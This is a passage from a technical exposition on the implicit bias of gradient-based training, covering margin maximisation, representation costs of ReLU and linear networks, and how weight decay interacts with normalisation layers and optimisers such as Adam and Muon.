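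Lyu and Li left open whether the direction settles. They had constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which it circles forever. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) proves that it does settle for networks built from common layers, such as linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. The theorem holds for any width and any distribution of the weights, but it still excludes skip connections and most biases. In the paper's experiments, the margins also settled in a standard DenseNet, an image classifier that has both.

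For ReLU networks the theorem covers only gradient flow. The version for gradient descent with finite steps requires a smooth network. Training also approaches the limit very slowly. With two layers, the norm of the parameters grows only like the square root of log t. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on the MNIST digits for 10,000 passes through the data, the normalised margin reached about 0.00018. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012, with a loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, so ordinary training had left the margin far from its limit.

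### Stationary points that are not minima

The KKT conditions are necessary for a minimum, but for a network they are not sufficient. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two hidden ReLU neurons, no biases and two training inputs, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both with label 1. Suppose the first neuron starts active on both inputs with a positive outgoing weight, and the second starts active on neither. The second neuron receives no gradient, so it never changes. The first neuron's weights grow without limit, and its incoming weights turn towards the direction (0, 1), halfway between the inputs. Scaled to margin 1, the limiting network has incoming weights (0, 2) and outgoing weight 2 for the first neuron, and zeros for the second. It computes 4·ReLU(x₂), and the sum of its squared weights is 8.

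It is much cheaper to give each input its own neuron. The function

(16/17)·[ReLU(x₁ + x₂/4) + ReLU(−x₁ + x₂/4)]

also has margin 1 on both examples, and its sum of squares is 16/√17 ≈ 3.88. The two functions disagree away from the data. At the input (1, 0), the first outputs 0 and the second outputs about 0.94.

The limit is not even a local minimum. Tilting the first neuron slightly towards the first input and shortening it can keep the first margin at 1 while lowering the second to 1 − 2ε. The second neuron can supply the missing 2ε. To first order, the first neuron's contribution to the sum of squares falls by 8ε and the second's rises by about 3.9ε. The KKT conditions don't reflect this improvement because they contain only first derivatives. The output of a neuron near zero is a product of two small numbers, so its first derivative vanishes at zero.

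The starting weights this example requires have positive probability under standard random initialisation, but they come up in only about 0.6% of cases when weights are drawn evenly from all directions, counting either order of the neurons. Depending on the inputs, the resulting sum of squares can exceed what is needed by any amount. With inputs (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), the same kind of start leads to a sum of squares of 200, when about 4 would be enough. Small changes to the inputs do not remove the effect.

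Vardi and colleagues also worked out how the guarantee depends on the architecture. One case is the diagonal network, in which each hidden neuron receives a single input and each layer in turn multiplies that input by one weight.

| Network | Limiting direction in the least-norm problem |
|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | Always a global minimum |
| Two-layer linear, no shared weights, every hidden neuron with non-zero incoming weights in the limit | Always a global minimum |
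| Two-layer ReLU, no shared weights, every hidden neuron with a non-zero total on every training input in the limit | Always a local minimum, sometimes not a global one |
| Two-layer fully connected ReLU, no further condition | Sometimes not a local minimum |
| Two-layer convolutional, linear or ReLU | Sometimes not a local minimum |
| Diagonal with three or more layers, linear or ReLU | Sometimes not a local minimum |

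The failures in the last two rows can occur even if every hidden neuron has a non-zero total on every training input. So the general theorem does not establish that training minimises the norm for ReLU networks. Balance still holds at a KKT point, as it does with weight decay, because rescaling a neuron there does not change the margins or, to first order, the norm.

### Very wide networks with one hidden layer

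Training gets trapped in the two-neuron example because no active neuron points in a useful direction. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) removes this trap by letting the number of hidden neurons go to infinity. If the initial neurons cover every direction, then any direction that would increase the normalised margin already has a neuron close to it, and that neuron can grow. Under the paper's conditions, the limit of gradient flow is a global solution of the margin problem.

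Their result also shows that the classifier has the largest margin relative to its variation norm. Up to normalisation, this norm is the smallest sum of squared weights and biases with which an infinitely wide network of this type can represent the function. Because the norm is defined on functions, the theorem also covers the translation from a bias in parameter space to a bias in function space.

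Its conditions are demanding:

- The width is infinite, and there is no estimate of how many neurons suffice or how long training takes.
- The initial neurons cover every direction, as Gaussian weights do in the limit of infinite width.
- The distribution of neuron directions converges during training, and so do the relative weights of the examples in the gradient. Chizat and Bach assume both and leave the proof open.
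- The activation is differentiable. This admits the square of a ReLU but not ReLU itself.

A separate theorem for ReLU replaces the finite training set with a continuous distribution of inputs and adds an assumption that Chizat and Bach consider too strong. Their experiments with 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons are more encouraging. Training both layers gave decision boundaries made of straight pieces, as expected from the variation norm. When only the output layer was trained, the boundaries were smooth, which fits the different norm that the theory assigns to that procedure.

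### Regression with one ReLU neuron

In regression the squared loss can reach zero at finite weights. Training stops there, so the path it took can still affect the final weights, whereas in classification the endless growth of the weights gradually removes that effect. For a single neuron f(x) = σ(w·x) with no outgoing weight and a strictly increasing activation σ, each target fixes the value of w·x. The argument for linear regression then applies, and gradient flow ends at the perfect fit nearest its starting point, provided that it reaches one.

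ReLU breaks the argument because a target of 0 requires only that w·x is not positive. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, analyse three training examples:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

The first two examples force w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1. For any positive γ, the third requires only w₃ ≤ 1. The least-norm fit has w₃ = 0, but gradient flow from zero does not find it. (The proof counts the slope of ReLU at zero as positive, since otherwise the weights would never leave the origin.) Early in training, the neuron is active on the third example, and fitting that example's target makes w₃ negative. Once w·x is negative for that example, the neuron outputs zero there and w₃ stops changing. It ends at about −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5.

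Suppose that gradient flow always ended at the perfect fit with the smallest value of some function R of the weights. The perfect fits are the same for every positive γ, so R would have to take its minimum over that one set at −0.04, at −0.11 and at −0.21, and would therefore be equal at all three. Vardi and Shamir extend this argument to all weight vectors and conclude that R must be constant everywhere except possibly at the origin. This leaves no useful R to translate into function space. Fibres play no part in the failure, since any non-zero w in this model is determined by its function.

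If the neuron also has a trainable outgoing weight v, gradient flow keeps v² − ‖w‖² constant, so training that starts near zero produces a nearly balanced neuron, with v² ≈ ‖w‖². Vardi and Shamir show that the only bias a function of the parameters can describe in this case is the one towards balance. It cannot describe a bias towards small norms or sparse weights among balanced settings. A rule for all two-layer ReLU networks would have to cover this case too.

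The theorem rules out an exact rule, but a small norm may still be a good description of the fit that training reaches. For the neuron without an outgoing weight, if gradient flow from zero reaches a perfect fit, the norm of that fit is at most twice the smallest possible. The proof tracks the distance from w to the least-norm fit w*. An active example with a positive target moves w·x towards w*·x. One with target 0 lowers w·x, which also moves it towards w*·x, since w*·x is at or below zero. The distance therefore starts at ‖w*‖ and never grows, so the final norm is at most 2‖w*‖. In the three-example problem with γ = 5, the final norm exceeds the smallest possible by less than 0.1%.

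### High-dimensional data

In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (March 2026), Lai, Wang and colleagues study how large the deviation is for typical data. They use gradient descent with finite steps on n random inputs, whose dimension d is so high that any two are almost perpendicular. If all coordinates have variance 1 and the targets have comparable sizes, the distance between the learned weights and the least-norm solution is of order √(n/d).

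The gap arises for the same reason as in the three-example problem. The neuron is active on every example at the start, so the first step also moves the weights in response to the negative targets. The neuron soon switches off on those examples, but that contribution to the weights remains. The least-norm solution does not include it, because the output on those examples only has to be zero. If all the targets are positive, gradient descent finds the least-norm solution exactly.

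Lai and colleagues call the two solutions very close in high dimensions. The absolute distance between them is small, but the least-norm solution shrinks at the same rate as d grows. Its norm is of order √(n₊/d), where n₊ is the number of positive targets. If positive and negative targets are about equally common, the distance stays a roughly constant fraction of that norm, however large d becomes. The two functions give similar outputs on a new random input mainly because both outputs are close to zero.

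The setting also covers only one neuron, or two with fixed outgoing weights of 1 and −1, and only the incoming weights are trained. The number of inputs per example must exceed a constant times n², where n is the number of examples, which for 1,000 examples means more than a million inputs. The starting weights must be small and make every neuron active on every example. The last condition matters because in simulations with random starts, a positive example that was inactive at the beginning stayed inactive, and training ended in a local minimum.

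### A problem in which every norm grows

Perhaps the Euclidean norm is just the wrong choice, and some other norm would describe regression. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, show that this hope fails for linear networks with several outputs. Their example is matrix completion: fill in a matrix from some of its entries. The network computes W = W₂W₁, and training fits three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, with the entry t unobserved:

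| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | t | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

Any norm of W eventually grows with |t|, so a matrix that minimises the norm must have t in some bounded range. For the common norms based on singular values, the minimum is at t = 0. A preference for low rank would instead favour large |t|, because although every completion has determinant −1 and therefore rank 2, the matrix gets relatively closer to rank 1 as |t| grows. The effective rank measures this closeness on a continuous scale. It is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are scaled to sum to 1, so it equals 2 when the two singular values are equal and approaches 1 when one dominates.

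| t | Singular values | Sum of singular values | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.00 |

The determinant explains what gradient flow does. Razin and Cohen start from small weights that satisfy W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, the version of balance for linear layers. From such a start no singular value of W can reach zero in finite time, so the determinant keeps its initial sign. If it starts out positive, then

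W₁₁W₂₂ > W₁₂W₂₁

throughout training. As the loss approaches zero, the right side approaches 1 and W₂₂ approaches 0, so W₁₁ has to grow without limit. When each observed entry is within 0.01 of its target, W₁₁ is already above 98. Every norm and quasi-norm of W diverges, and the effective rank falls towards 1. Under the random initialisation that Razin and Cohen consider, this happens with a probability of at least one half. It also happens with more than two layers and after small changes to the observed values.

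Weight decay gives a different answer for the same network and data. The smallest sum of squared weights for a given W is twice the sum of its singular values, so the global minimum with a vanishing penalty has t = 0. An earlier conjecture held that gradient descent from small weights would reach the same solution without a penalty. The example refutes the general idea behind that conjecture, that training minimises a norm. Razin and Cohen propose low rank as a better description. They also found a tendency towards low rank in experiments with tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a certain class of non-linear networks. Whether ReLU networks share this tendency remains a hypothesis.

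### Changing the optimiser

These results all concern gradient descent or its continuous version, but people usually train large networks with other optimisers. Bao notes that researchers have extended the margin results to Adam, AdamW, steepest descent, mirror descent and spectral descent, and that the limit is typically a largest-margin direction for a non-Euclidean norm. The norm to expect depends on the form of the optimiser's steps.

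Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every parameter by the same amount, which lowers the loss fastest for a given limit on the change in any single parameter. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If the gradient is steady, the ratio is close to 1 or −1, so Adam behaves like sign descent.

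The choice already matters for a linear classifier with one training example, input (1, 2) with label 1. As in the regression example with the same input, gradient descent from zero reaches margin 1 at the least-norm point, (1/5, 2/5). Sign descent increases both weights equally and reaches margin 1 at (1/3, 1/3), where the larger weight is as small as possible. On the input (4, −3), the first classifier outputs −0.4 and the second outputs 1/3, so they classify it differently.

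Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices, averages the gradient over recent steps and then makes its singular values approximately equal. Without the averaging, and with exactly equal singular values, this is the fastest descent for a given spectral norm, the largest singular value of the step. Spectral descent works on the same principle. Consider a 2 × 2 weight matrix W and one example with label 1, for which the output is 2W₁₁ + W₁₂ + W₂₁ + 2W₂₂. The gradient direction never changes, so each optimiser follows a straight line from zero until the margin is 1:

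| Optimiser | Norm that it keeps smallest | First row of W | Second row of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean norm of all entries | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2 |
| Sign descent | Largest entry | 1/6, 1/6 | 1/6, 1/6 |
| Muon without averaging | Largest singular value | 1/4, 0 | 0, 1/4 |

Sign descent produces a rank-1 matrix, and the other two produce rank-2 matrices. In both examples, the output is linear in the parameters. With hidden layers, an optimiser can stop before reaching its minimum, as gradient descent does in the two-neuron example.

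AdamW also changes the meaning of weight decay. With plain gradient descent, subtracting γλθ at each step is equivalent to penalising the sum of squares. With updates of size γ in each parameter, as in sign descent, the rule becomes

θ ← (1 − γλ)θ − γ·sign(gradient).

A weight that is at most 1/λ in absolute value before a step is still at most (1 − γλ)/λ + γ = 1/λ after it. Where training settles, each weight either has zero gradient or sits at the limit, where moving it further out would reduce the loss. These are the first-order conditions for minimising the loss with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. The usual λ = 0.1 gives a limit of 10. When the gradient keeps changing sign between batches, the updates partly cancel and the decay keeps the weight well below that limit.

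A different parameter cost gives a different cost on functions. The functions 5·ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) can each be computed by one neuron without a bias. Both have a maximum slope of 5, and the smallest sum of squared weights is 10 for both. If the cost is instead the largest weight, the cheapest setting for the first function has outgoing weight √5 and incoming weights (√5, 0), at a cost of about 2.24. The second function can use outgoing weight 2 and incoming weights (1.5, 2), at a cost of 2. Rotating the inputs turns one function into the other, which changes the cost based on the largest weight but not the one based on squared weights.

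## Turning a parameter norm into a cost on functions

The last example compared two functions by the cheapest parameter setting for each. The same comparison works for any model and any penalty. If C(θ) is the parameter cost, the representation cost of a function f is

R(f) = inf { C(θ) : f_θ = f },

where f_θ is the function that the network computes with parameters θ. The infimum, written inf, is the largest number that no cost in the fibre falls below. It equals the minimum if some setting reaches it. For one ReLU neuron with slope a and C(θ) = v² + w², the representation cost is 2|a|.

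### The equivalence

Let L(f) be the training loss. It depends on the parameters only through the function, so we can minimise the penalised objective in two stages, first within each fibre and then across fibres:

inf over θ of [L(f_θ) + λC(θ)]
= inf over f of [L(f) + λ · inf { C(θ) : f_θ = f }]
= inf over f of [L(f) + λR(f)].

Here f ranges over the functions that the network can compute. If θ* minimises the first line, then C(θ*) = R(f_θ*), because a setting that computes the same function with a smaller C would have the same loss and a lower objective. Therefore f_θ* minimises the last line. Conversely, if f* minimises the last line and some setting θ computes f* with C(θ) = R(f*), then θ minimises the first line.

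For the single neuron fitted to the target 6 in the first section, the problem becomes minimising (a − 6)² + 2λ|a| over the slope a instead of the two weights.

The argument also covers exact fitting. If L is zero for functions that fit the data and infinite for all others, the equivalence implies that the least-norm setting computes the minimum-norm interpolant. The same argument applies to the margin problem for classifiers, with margins of at least 1 in place of an exact fit.

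Ongie and Parhi set up the theory for arbitrary parametric models and non-negative parameter costs, not just ReLU networks and squared weights, and trace the idea back to work on smoothing and regularisation in the 1970s. Neyshabur and colleagues gave an early form for ReLU networks in 2014. The proof is mostly routine, and the hard part is finding a formula for R that doesn't involve the parameters.

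### From squares to products

For a network with one hidden layer, most of that work is a single inequality. Take

f(x) = Σ vₕ·ReLU(wₕ·x),

where neuron h has incoming weights wₕ and outgoing weight vₕ, and let C(θ) be half the sum of squared weights. The factor of one half only removes a 2 from the results. The arithmetic mean of two non-negative numbers is at least their geometric mean, so for each neuron

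½(v² + ‖w‖²) ≥ |v|·‖w‖.

The two sides are equal when the neuron is balanced. If neither v nor w is zero, multiplying w by √(|v|/‖w‖) and dividing v by the same number balances the neuron.

For example, a neuron with v = 20 and w = (3, 4) has ‖w‖ = 5 and a cost of ½(400 + 25) = 212.5. The rescaling factor is √(20/5) = 2, which gives v = 10 and w = (6, 8). This reduces the cost to ½(100 + 100) = 100, the product of 20 and 5.

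After balancing, the penalty on squares becomes a sum of products, Σ|vₕ|·‖wₕ‖. Rescaling every neuron so that ‖wₕ‖ = 1 leaves these products unchanged, so the penalty becomes Σ|vₕ|. Thus, as Neyshabur and colleagues proved, penalising all the squared weights is equivalent to limiting each neuron's incoming weights to norm 1 and penalising the absolute values of the outgoing weights. Penalties on absolute values tend to set some weights exactly to zero, so weight decay in such a network favours solutions with few active neurons, even though the original penalty does not include the number of neurons. With several outputs, the norm of each neuron's outgoing weight vector replaces |vₕ|.

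Balancing is only part of the minimisation, because there may be several ways to divide a function among neurons. If two duplicate neurons each have incoming norm 1, outgoing weights of 1,001 and −999 give the same function as weights of 1 and 1, but the sum of products is 2,000 for the first pair and 2 for the second. R(f) is the smallest sum over all such divisions.

The cost also depends on whether the penalty includes the biases. ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 10) both have a cost of 1 if only the weights are penalised. If the biases are penalised too, each counts as one more incoming weight, which raises the cost of ReLU(x − 10) to √101, about 10. Functions with folds far from the origin then have a high cost. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, leave the biases unpenalised and warn that penalising them would substantially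 change the results.

### The same functions at different costs

The effect of the parametrisation is easiest to see when the set of functions stays fixed. Take linear functions of two inputs, f(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, and one training example with input (1, 2) and target 5. A perfect fit must satisfy

β₁ + 2β₂ = 5.

If β₁ and β₂ are themselves the parameters, the least-norm fit is the point of this line nearest the origin, (1, 2).

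Now write each coefficient as a product, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, and penalise half the sum of squares of u and v. The model can compute exactly the same functions as before. By the inequality above, the cheapest way to write βᵢ costs |βᵢ|, so

R(f) = |β₁| + |β₂|.

At (1, 2) this cost is 3, and at (0, 2.5) it is 2.5. No perfect fit is cheaper, since

|β₁| + |β₂| ≥ ½|β₁| + |β₂| ≥ ½|β₁ + 2β₂| = 2.5,

and the first inequality is an equality only if β₁ = 0. The selected function ignores the first input.

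In a third version, the model is an ordinary two-layer linear network. Each hidden neuron computes wₕ·x, and β = Σ vₕwₕ. The sum of the products |vₕ|‖wₕ‖ is at least ‖β‖ by the triangle inequality, and a single hidden neuron can attain this bound. The selected function again has β = (1, 2).

| Parameters | Cost of the function | Selected (β₁, β₂) | Output at (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₁ and β₂ | Half the squared Euclidean norm of β | (1, 2) | 0 |
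| βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ | Sum of the absolute values | (0, 2.5) | −2.5 |
| β = Σ vₕwₕ | Euclidean norm of β | (1, 2) | 0 |

All three rows use the same functions and data, and the same kind of penalty. The first and third costs have different formulas but rank functions in the same order, and only the order matters for exact fitting. *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks* (Dai, Karzand and Srebro, 2021) therefore treats two costs as the same measure of complexity if one is a strictly increasing function of the other.

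The difference between the first two rows remains when the fit need not be exact. With the squared loss and λ = 1, the first model gives about (0.91, 1.82), so both coefficients shrink by the same proportion. The second model gives (0, 2.375), with the first coefficient still exactly zero. These solutions minimise the penalised objective. Gradient descent without a penalty can end elsewhere, depending on its starting point.

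Dai and colleagues also study the reverse problem of choosing a cost on functions and looking for a network that produces it from squared weights. The linear networks they consider cannot produce every cost. For example, none of them can produce the elastic net, a common penalty that combines squares and absolute values, although other parametrisations can.

### Global and local minima

The equivalence is between the lowest values of two objectives, so it applies to global minima. A parameter setting can be a local minimum even though an arbitrarily small change to its function could lower the function-space objective.

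Take the two training examples from the previous section, target 1 at x = 1 and target 2 at x = −1, but give the network two neurons without biases. The penalty is again 0.1 times the full sum of squared weights. Here are two settings that compute 0.9·ReLU(x):

| | First neuron (v, w) | Second neuron (v, w) | Sum of squares | Local minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | (√0.45, √0.45) | (√0.45, √0.45) | 1.8 | Yes |
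| Setting B | (√0.9, √0.9) | (0, 0) | 1.8 | No |

In setting A, both neurons are active only for positive inputs, and small changes to the weights cannot alter that, so the output at x = −1 stays at zero and the objective cannot fall below 4.19. In setting B, the second neuron can move to (ε, −ε), which adds ε²·ReLU(−x) to the function. For small ε, this lowers the loss by about 4ε² and raises the penalty by 0.2ε².

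The two settings compute the same function f and have the same parameter norm, so R(f), like any other quantity that depends only on f, is the same for both. Function space has no trap at f, because adding a little ReLU(−x) immediately lowers the objective. The global minimum is 0.9·ReLU(x) + 1.9·ReLU(−x), with an objective of 0.58. More generally, Savarese and colleagues point out that R is convex when width is unlimited, so for a convex loss every local minimum in function space is global. The problem in parameter space is not convex, so a theorem about R describes the trained network only if training avoids traps like setting A.

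### How many neurons are enough

The equivalence covers only functions that a particular architecture can compute, and R may depend on the width. A single neuron without a bias can compute ReLU(x) or ReLU(−x) but not their sum. For the two training examples above, the lowest objective is therefore 1.39 with one neuron and 0.58 with two.

Formulas for R usually assume unlimited width. For one hidden layer, Neyshabur and colleagues show that a network with more hidden neurons than training examples reaches the same minimum. The loss depends only on the network's outputs at the n training inputs, so each neuron affects it only through the list of that neuron's n outputs. If the outgoing weights have a total absolute value of B, the network's list of outputs is a weighted average of the neurons' lists, each multiplied by B or −B. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in n-dimensional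 space is also a weighted average of at most n + 1 of them. We can therefore get the same outputs at the training inputs, at the same total cost, with at most n + 1 neurons.

This guarantee requires more than 50,000 hidden neurons for the 50,000 MNIST digits in the experiments of Neyshabur and colleagues, although 32 were enough to fit the digits. The condition is sufficient but may be far from necessary. At smaller widths, the unlimited-width formula gives only a lower bound on the cost.

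### Costs that no setting reaches

The infimum in the definition of R may not be attained. Suppose a network has no output bias and the penalty leaves out the hidden biases. To compute the constant function 1, a neuron can have incoming weights of zero, a bias of 1/ε and an outgoing weight of ε. The penalty is then ½ε², which we can make as small as we like. The representation cost is therefore zero, but no setting has zero penalty, because computing 1 requires a nonzero outgoing weight. Training that kept reducing the penalty would push the bias towards infinity while the function stayed the same.

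A sequence of networks can also converge to a function that no finite network computes. Consider the function that is 0 for negative x, x²/2 between 0 and 1, and x − ½ from there on. A ReLU network of any finite size is made of straight pieces, so it cannot reproduce the curve. It can connect points on the curve by straight lines, with folds at 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. If the incoming weights are 1, the outgoing weights are 1/(2n) at the two ends and 1/n in between:

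| Neurons | Largest error | Sum of outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03125 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.00125 | 1 |
| 101 | 0.0000125 | 1 |

The error goes to zero, and the cost with unpenalised biases is 1 at every step. Since networks of cost 1 come arbitrarily close to the curve, it would make little sense to call the curve infinitely complex. Savarese and colleagues therefore define a function's extended cost as the smallest cost at which networks can approximate it to any accuracy. The extended cost of this curve is at most 1.

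For general models, Ongie and Parhi likewise define the extended cost of f as the lowest limit of R along sequences of networks that converge to f. The functions with finite extended cost form the model's native space. This cost depends on the notion of convergence used, so a theorem about R has to include that choice too.

Extending the cost does not change the lowest value of the objective if the loss depends continuously on the outputs at finitely many inputs. If networks gₖ converge to f and their costs converge to R(f), their losses converge to L(f), so the objective values of these ordinary networks converge to that of f. Exact fitting needs another argument, because a network close to a perfect fit may miss every target slightly. Ongie and Parhi correct the errors by adding small multiples of other functions from the class. This requires that the model can match any list of targets,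 that sums of its functions stay in the class, and that small corrections have a small cost.

When the lowest values agree, every optimal parameter setting gives an optimal function in the extended problem. But an optimal function in the native space corresponds to an optimal setting only if the network can compute it and some setting attains its extended cost.

Limits behave differently when the width is fixed. Martinet and Bungert prove that with one hidden layer and a fixed number of neurons, a limit of networks is again such a network, provided that the convergence is strong enough to rule out jumps. This fails with two hidden layers. They construct a function that networks with hidden layers of four and six neurons can approximate arbitrarily well, in both its values and its slopes, but cannot compute, although a larger ReLU network can. The parameters of the approximating networks must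 grow without bound, so the cost grows too, and the extended cost at these widths is infinite. Weight decay therefore rules out this kind of limit, but not the quadratic curve, which networks can approximate at a bounded cost by using more and more neurons.

### Normalisation layers

Calculating R may not be useful in a network with normalisation layers. Batch normalisation takes a neuron's weighted sums over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies by a trainable gain γ and adds a trainable shift. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by a positive number c also multiplies the sums, their mean and their standard deviation by c, so the normalised values don't change. For inputs 1, 2 and 3 and a single weight w, they are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, whether w is 1 or 0.01.

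The penalty falls from 1 to 0.0001 between these two settings, and it can fall as close to zero as we like. In a network where a normalisation layer follows all the penalised weights, the infimum over the fibre is therefore R(f) = 0 for every function f, so the penalty does not distinguish between functions. Here we ignore the tiny constant that software adds to avoid division by zero.

van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, drew this conclusion and concluded that λ has no effect on which functions are optimal. Penalising the gains as well changes little in a ReLU network, because the next normalisation layer cancels their scale in turn. Only the gains of the last layer carry a real penalty.

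Yet weight decay does change the results of training in such networks. van Laarhoven's explanation is that it controls how far each step turns the weights. Suppose that the loss depends only on the direction of w. Making w ten times longer divides the gradient by ten, since the same absolute change in w now has a tenth of the effect. The step of gradient descent is then ten times shorter, and it acts on a vector ten times longer, so the direction changes a hundred times less. The effective learning rate is proportional to

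η/‖w‖²

for learning rate η. For Adam, which divides out the size of the gradient, it is proportional to η/‖w‖.

The gradient is perpendicular to w, because moving along w does not change the loss. By Pythagoras, every gradient step makes w longer. Without weight decay, the weights keep growing and the effective learning rate keeps falling. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), the effective learning rate of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 without weight decay fell by a factor of ten over the first 50 passes through the data. With weight decay, the rate stayed roughly constant within each stage of training. The effective learning rate accounted for nearly all of the improvement in generalisation from weight decay.

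With weight decay, the norm settles where growth and shrinkage cancel. For a K × C weight matrix trained with AdamW, each step adds an amount proportional to η²KC to the squared norm, and the decay removes about 2ηλ‖W‖². The two are equal when ‖W‖² is proportional to KCη/λ, so the relative size of a step, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, is proportional to

√(ηλ).

Doubling the learning rate while halving the weight decay therefore leaves the relative step unchanged. Plain gradient descent also settles at a relative step of order √(ηλ). Accordingly, in van Laarhoven's experiments with CIFAR-10 photographs, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to λ. Resetting the weights to norm 1 after each step almost eliminated the effect of λ.

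### Weight decay in large language models

Transformers are only approximately insensitive to the scale of their weights. A weight matrix W typically acts on a normalised vector multiplied by trainable gains γ, so multiplying W by c and dividing γ by c leaves the function unchanged. If the penalty omits the gains, the penalty on W can again be made arbitrarily close to zero without changing the function. If it includes them, W and γ behave like a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and the setting with the smallest penalty balances them. Adjusting the gains may not compensate for rescaling every matrix at once, and skip connections introduce further dependence on scale.

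Even so, recent experiments suggest that in language models weight decay affects the training loss mainly through step size. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues studied how to reuse a learning rate tuned on a small model for a wider one in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025). A popular rule, μP, divides the learning rate by m when the width grows by a factor of m. If λ stays the same, the relative steps late in training shrink by a factor of √m. In LLaMA models of up to a billion parameters, the learning rate transferred well when they multiplied λ by m, which kept ηλ constant. They describe weight decay as a second learning-rate setting.

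If the size of the weights matters mainly through its effect on the training steps, one can fix that size and set the steps directly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Hyperball, which returns each attention and feedforward matrix to its initial norm after every step, so training cannot be reducing the squared norm of these matrices. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% more efficient than AdamW, measured by the text needed to reach the same loss, while Muon with ordinary weight decay was about 10% more efficient. Other optimisers, such as AdamP, slow the growth of the norm by removing the part of each step that lengthens the weights, according to the account of earlier work in *MuonGS* (2026).

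Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with different learning rates η and weight norms ‖W‖ but gave them the same ratio η/‖W‖ at each step. Across 26 comparisons, with models of 100 million to a billion parameters, the losses differed by less than 0.005 on average. Changing only the random initial weights or the order of the data changed the loss by 0.011 to 0.016 in the configuration where they measured it.

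They then compared a run with λ = 0.1 to one without weight decay. When they adjusted the second run's learning rate to give the same ratio, its loss stayed within 0.0048 of the first run's on average. In another experiment, letting the weights grow faster late in training gave a lower final loss than weight decay with λ = 0.3. The faster fall in the effective learning rate explains that improvement, which a preference for small weights would not.

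Scale symmetry alone does not explain why the losses match so closely. In a model without normalised queries and keys, fixing the gains of the remaining normalisation layers made the network less sensitive to the scale of its weights, but the average difference between losses rose from 0.0052 to 0.0184. Liu and colleagues do not explain the mechanism, and they limit their claim to the loss because models with equal losses can still compute different functions.

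Weight decay can also affect a model in ways that don't show up in its pretraining loss. Han and colleagues pretrained a billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on 140 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter. Of the values they tried, λ = 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but λ = 0.3 gave the best results after further training on reasoning tasks. Stronger weight decay also regularised the attention matrices and reduced overfitting to the training data. It is unclear how much of this would remain if the effective learning rates were equal. Some of it could come from a cost on functions, because parts of a transformer have no normalisation layer to cancel the penalty. For example, if the product of an attention head's value and output matrices is fixed and nonzero, the sum of their squared weights has a positive minimum.

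## Working out the cost for networks with one hidden layer

For networks with one hidden layer, the representation cost has formulas that do not involve the parameters. These formulas start from the result of the balancing step, which is that if every neuron's incoming weights have norm 1, the cost of a function is the smallest possible sum of absolute outgoing weights. Unless stated otherwise, the penalty in this section is half the sum of squared weights, excluding biases, and the number of neurons is unlimited.

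### One input

With a single input, an incoming weight of norm 1 is either 1 or −1. A neuron with outgoing weight v therefore contributes either v·ReLU(x − t), which is active to the right of its fold at t, or v·ReLU(t − x), which is active to the left. In both cases, the slope of the function increases by v as x passes t from left to right. If the slope of f changes by c at t, the outgoing weights of the neurons that fold there must add up to c, so their absolute values add up to at least |c|. The cost of f is therefore at least the sum of the absolute values of all its slope changes, which we can write as ∫|f″(x)| dx, where f″ is the second derivative.

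The slopes at the two ends give another lower bound. Far to the right, only the right-facing neurons are active, so the slope f′(+∞) is the sum of their outgoing weights. Far to the left, f′(−∞) is minus the sum for the left-facing neurons. So f′(−∞) + f′(+∞) is the sum of all outgoing weights with some of the signs reversed, and its absolute value cannot exceed the cost. Savarese and colleagues proved that the larger of the two bounds is the exact cost:

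R(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

To reach it, we choose which way each neuron faces. Turning a neuron around changes the function only by a linear term. By dividing each slope change between right-facing and left-facing neurons, we can give f′(−∞) + f′(+∞) any value between −∫|f″| and ∫|f″| without adding outgoing weight. Outside that range, the network needs more outgoing weight to produce the linear part.

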